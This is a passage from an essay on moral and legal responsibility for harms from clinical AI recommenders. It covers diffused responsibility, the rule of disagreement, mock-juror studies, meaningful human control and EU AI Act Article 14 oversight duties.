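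An error may slip through even if everyone took proper care, as Matthias could reply. But a medical error that nobody could reasonably have caught may be the same kind of accident as one in another of his examples, in which a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible for that loss and that society bears the cost. The premise is more plausible for an AI agent that plans its own steps, because its makers and users have less chance to test in advance what it will do.

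List rejects the third premise, at least in principle. He argues that if we can hold corporations responsible, we cannot rule out AI systems just because they are not human. Sparrow would answer that we cannot punish something that cannot suffer. Corporations don't feel pain, but they have money to lose and members who can respond to criticism. The recommender on the ward has neither, and it cannot understand a complaint, so blaming it would achieve no more than repairing it would. The third premise therefore holds for systems like this. But we would look first to the people who built, bought and used the system, whether we regard it as the physician's instrument or as her junior partner.

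That leaves a narrow gap in responsibility for serious harms that highly autonomous systems cause even though everyone involved took proper care. The bleed on the ward does not fall in this gap if the developer never tested the program on low-weight patients.

### Many hands and diffused responsibility

In many cases, several people have each done something slightly wrong. The developer might have mentioned the missing tests only on page 70 of the manual. The hospital's buyers might not have asked about light patients, and the physician might have noticed how thin the patient was without wondering whether the system suited him. This is the problem of many hands. It differs from a responsibility gap because there are too many candidates for blame, and it is hard to say how much each deserves.

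When something goes wrong, people expect an account of what happened, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that a complex system makes that account harder to give. A hospital can make it easier by recording which version of the program ran, who approved it and what the physician saw on her screen. Such records can help identify who was responsible, but not if there is a true responsibility gap, meaning that no one was.

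Bleher and Braun think that responsibility in the clinic is usually diffused rather than missing. Diffusion means that it is possible to attribute responsibility to several agents in several ways. Their example is a "digital tumour board", a neural network that scores radiation, systemic therapy (such as chemotherapy) and surgery for patients with breast cancer. It learned from physicians' past decisions, and it also shows similar cases. If it recommends surgery and a patient comes to harm who would have done better with radiotherapy, responsibility is diffuse at each of three levels:

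- **Causal.** The error may have come from the training data, the algorithm, the patient's records or the way the physician used the result, and even the developers may be unable to tell which.
- **Moral.** The physician may have disagreed with the system but followed it because it had always been right before. It is unclear whether she alone should answer for the harm, or also the people who built the system and those who introduced it.
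- **Legal.** Someone has to compensate the patient. In a German hospital, depending on the contracts, this may be the attending physician, the medical director, the hospital or all of them.

Responsibility at one level does not always mean responsibility at another. A biased set of past decisions could cause the harm even though the people who made those decisions have no duty to this patient. Bleher and Braun conclude that people can use AI without creating a responsibility gap. A gap arises when they manage the diffusion of responsibility badly, for example if everyone assumes that someone else will act, as bystanders often do in an emergency.

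This describes the ward better than the argument for a general gap does, because most of the ward's failures are failures to divide up the work. Even good management may leave some harms with no one to blame, but it can ensure that someone investigates the bleed, explains it to the patient and compensates him.

### The clinician's dilemma

A simpler answer is that the physician is always responsible, because the system only advises her and she makes the decision. Braun and colleagues object that this becomes less plausible as systems become more complex. When a program finds patterns in far more data than she could examine, it is unrealistic to expect her to second-guess the result. They conclude that either responsible clinicians refrain from using tools that are powerful and potentially beneficial but somewhat opaque, or we have to rethink how we attribute responsibility and liability.

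If the system would prevent clots that physicians miss, the first option will leave some patients worse off because a conscientious physician refused to use it. Under the second option, the physician could still be responsible for what she can judge, such as whether the system suits this patient and whether she has listened to him, while the developer and the hospital answer for the accuracy of the risk estimates. This division matches responsibility to what each party can know, as the epistemic condition requires.

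By Douer and Meyer's measure, a physician who almost always follows the system would have a small share in the result, but that does not reduce her duties. She may still be to blame for a patient's bleed if he had told her about an earlier one and she should have treated him differently because of it.

### When the physician departs from the advice

The dilemma is hardest when the physician disagrees with the system. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, compare the system's output with a second opinion from a colleague. When two physicians disagree, each can give reasons and challenge the other's, and the physician in charge must justify her final choice. If a system cannot give reasons, she can either adopt a diagnosis she cannot confirm or reject it without being able to explain fully why it is wrong. The burden of proof shifts to her, although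 she has less information than she would in a dispute with a colleague.

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". The physician forms her own opinion and compares it with the system's. If they agree, she needs to do nothing more. If the system's opinion is too far from hers, she consults another physician. This takes much less work than getting a human second opinion on every patient, and it gives her someone to reason with when she most needs it.

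The rule works less well when the physician and the system make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about 10 patients in every 100 when choosing between "start" and "withhold". If their errors are independent, they will disagree about 18 patients, whose cases will go to a second physician, and both will be wrong about 1 patient, whose case the rule will miss. If both rely on the same incomplete records, they might disagree about only 4 patients and both be wrong about 8. The rule would then miss more errors, while the frequent agreement would make the decisions look safer than they were.

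Physicians may also agree with the system too easily. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 5 to 30 per cent of clinical decisions involve "false confirmation", in which a clinician uncritically accepts an AI's agreement with her mistaken first assessment. In a reply to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand question whether only disagreement increases the physician's burden, which they would rather call a burden of justification. They are right that agreement needs a justification too, because the patient can ask why he should take the drug whether or not the system recommended it.

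The physician may also look at the system's answer first and work backwards to a diagnosis that fits. Kempt and Nagel acknowledge this risk in a shorter piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021). They suggest using a system that only reacts to the physician's opinion and appealing to her professional ethics. The technical solution is more promising than the ethical appeal, because a physician with 300 cases to finish has a strong incentive to look first.

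Braun and colleagues doubt that "deviating" is the right word, since it implies one correct course of action, and there may not be one on the ward. If the physician withholds the drug because the patient would rather risk a clot than a bleed, she has not made a mistake.

A physician is not entitled to ignore good advice. In *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, Funer and Wiesing (2024) argue that physicians have professional autonomy only because it helps them serve patients, so it may justifiably shrink if something else serves patients better. They think physicians still need it, given the limits of current systems, and set three conditions for exercising it. A physician needs enough information about the system and its output, the skills to integrate that output into her decision, and a setting where she can depart from the output when she has good reason. A hospital can meet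 the first two conditions but fail the third if it questions physicians every time they override the system and never when they agree with it.

### How jurors and the public assign blame

The third condition also depends on what a physician expects to happen if she is wrong. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the physician more favourably if she had accepted the advice than if she had rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not improve their judgement of her in the same way.

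In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues had 1,334 US adults act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient:

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50% | 64% |
| It found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. The radiologist was considerably more likely to lose when the AI system had disagreed with them, but the system's agreement gave little or no protection. Unlike the participants, real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, so the percentages may differ in court.

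Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, had 1,653 members of the German public read about a physician checking a woman for breast cancer with advice from either an AI system or a colleague. Respondents rated the moral responsibility of everyone involved from 0 to 6. When the diagnosis was wrong, the physician received almost the same rating for following incorrect AI advice as for overruling correct advice. The contrast with the mock jurors may arise because the German ratings of physicians averaged above 5, which left little room for a difference. The jurors also answered a legal question rather than a moral one.

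Respondents did vary how much responsibility they assigned to the others. Their ratings for the AI's developers averaged 3.56 if the physician had followed the AI's incorrect advice, but 1.14 if she had overruled correct advice. For the AI system itself, the averages were 2.72 and 0.87. Many philosophers think it makes no sense to hold such a system morally responsible, but respondents did so to some extent, especially those who thought machines might become conscious.

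Krügel and colleagues also added up the ratings for everyone in each story. For wrong diagnoses, the total was 13.70 with an AI adviser and 15.77 with a human one, which they interpret as a responsibility gap. But the stories with an AI adviser had one fewer person to rate, because the AI replaced the human adviser. Across all the stories, the human adviser averaged about 3.5 points, more than the 2.07-point difference. Respondents therefore seem to have assigned part of the human adviser's responsibility to the remaining people, mainly the developers and the hospital's management.

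### Tracking and tracing

A physician's right to overrule the system gives her less control than it seems to if she expects to lose in court whenever she overrules it and is wrong. The term "meaningful human control" is meant to distinguish real control from control that is only formal. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it still has no generally accepted definition.

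The most developed account of human control is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It builds on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Their theory requires that the process leading to an action respond to reasons and be the agent's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both requirements to decisions that people make through machines.

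Their first condition is **tracking**. A decision-making system, which may include people as well as software, must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Getting the right answer by luck is not enough. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A treatment recommender fails in the same way if it does well only because the hospital where developers tested it had few patients with failing kidneys.

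The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and must also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility to his decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check before take-off that it will let him do what he may have to do.

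Tracing can fail even if everybody is competent and well-meaning. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, so nobody both knows its limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The same happens on the ward if the developer knows the program is untested on light patients but leaves such matters to physicians, while the physician accepts responsibility for her orders but believes the program suits everyone.

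The two conditions apply to the three versions of the ward case as follows:

| Version | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | The program ignores the patient's fear of bleeding, but the physician can take it into account | Met if the physician knows the program's limits and accepts that the order is hers |
| Integrative | Harder, because a fact the system did not gather may never reach the physician | Met if she, or someone else at the hospital, also understands how it selects evidence |
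| Fully automated | Met only if the system asks about the patient's wishes, or refers him to someone who will | Met if, for example, a manager understands how it fails and accepts responsibility for its use |

The fully automated version can therefore be under meaningful human control. The conventional version can lack it if the physician signs whatever the program recommends, because nothing in the process then responds to the patient's fear. The hospital can also make tracking easier by limiting the cases a system handles, much as separate lanes would spare self-driving cars from dealing with cyclists. Utah's prescription programme, for example, excludes new treatments and controlled substances.

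Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say whose reasons a system should track. They accept that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. On the ward, the developer's reasons for counting a clot as worse than a bleed may conflict with the patient's reasons for fearing a bleed more. The patient's reasons should normally prevail because it is his treatment, but that principle comes from medical ethics, not from the definition of control.

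Tracing also requires someone to understand the system, but not to have power over it. A manager could know exactly how the night-time system fails, and accept the blame for it, but be unable to switch it off. The two conditions are meant to be necessary, not sufficient, so the theory leaves room to add that someone who understands the system must also be able to stop or change it.

### Proposals for clinics and Article 14

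Braun and colleagues limit automation more strictly. They hold that important clinical choices, such as choosing treatments and weighing risks, need human supervision, reflection and approval. The fully automated version would fail this standard even if it met both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. Omeljančiuk and colleagues are equally strict and set five requirements: the primacy of clinical judgement, no forced automation, traceability and explainability, openness with patients, and clinicians' continuing authority.

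Braun and colleagues propose several ways to put human control into practice. They call for certification of algorithms and developers, and suggest that approval could depend on evidence that a system reliably improves patients' outcomes. They also discuss strict liability (which does not depend on fault), compulsory insurance and legal personhood for AI systems, without endorsing any of them. Because a system's quality depends on people's willingness to share their data, they want patients to help manage how others use it. They also want clinicians to deliberate with patients about any risks that remain after the system has given its answer.

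This covers more than a duty to keep someone watching the machine, which is the main concern of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
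- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

Under Article 26, deployers must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this applied yet in December 2026, because the AI Omnibus had postponed Article 14 and the duty to supply instructions to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. If the ward system counts as high-risk, it will probably be as a medical device, so the later date would apply.

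Article 14 comes close to meeting the first half of the tracing condition, because it requires that overseers can understand the system. It does not require them to realise that others will hold them responsible. Its purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is narrower than tracking all the relevant reasons. A recommender that gave no weight to the patient's fear of bleeding could comply, as long as the physician was able to override it. The article sets no minimum time for a review, though a regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a decision in 1.2 seconds.

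### The human who absorbs the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that putting a person in charge of an automated system can protect the system, because the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure that others did more to cause. She called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

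One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated that it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators acted on that indication and received much of the blame. A physician who approves 300 recommendations a day is in a similar position. Her approval prevents few errors, but it allows the hospital and the developer to blame her for those that get through.

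This is a serious objection to any rule that only requires a human in the loop, and training alone does not answer it. A well-trained physician with 96 seconds for each case still can't find out what is missing from a patient's records, and her training may make her look more culpable. Sparrow raised a related problem for autonomous weapons. He expected that requiring a human operator's approval would work only for a while, because the weapons' military advantages are also reasons to let them fire without waiting for it.

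To answer Elish, a hospital would have to show that the person it holds responsible could have prevented the harm. The test with simulated patients described earlier would measure how many errors its physicians catch under normal conditions. If they catch 9 in 10, their review is a real safeguard, and a physician who carelessly misses one bears some responsibility. If they catch only 1 in 10, the hospital has no good grounds for blaming a physician who misses an error, and the managers who set the workload should answer for the result. A physician who records a good reason for overriding the advice should not face a penalty just because the advice turned out to be right.

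Compensation should not depend on finding someone to blame, because that gives an injured patient a strong reason to pursue the physician, whose name is on the order. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps by treating software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective program will be able to claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a program was not defective but the hospital used it on the wrong patients, the hospital's insurance could cover the harm.
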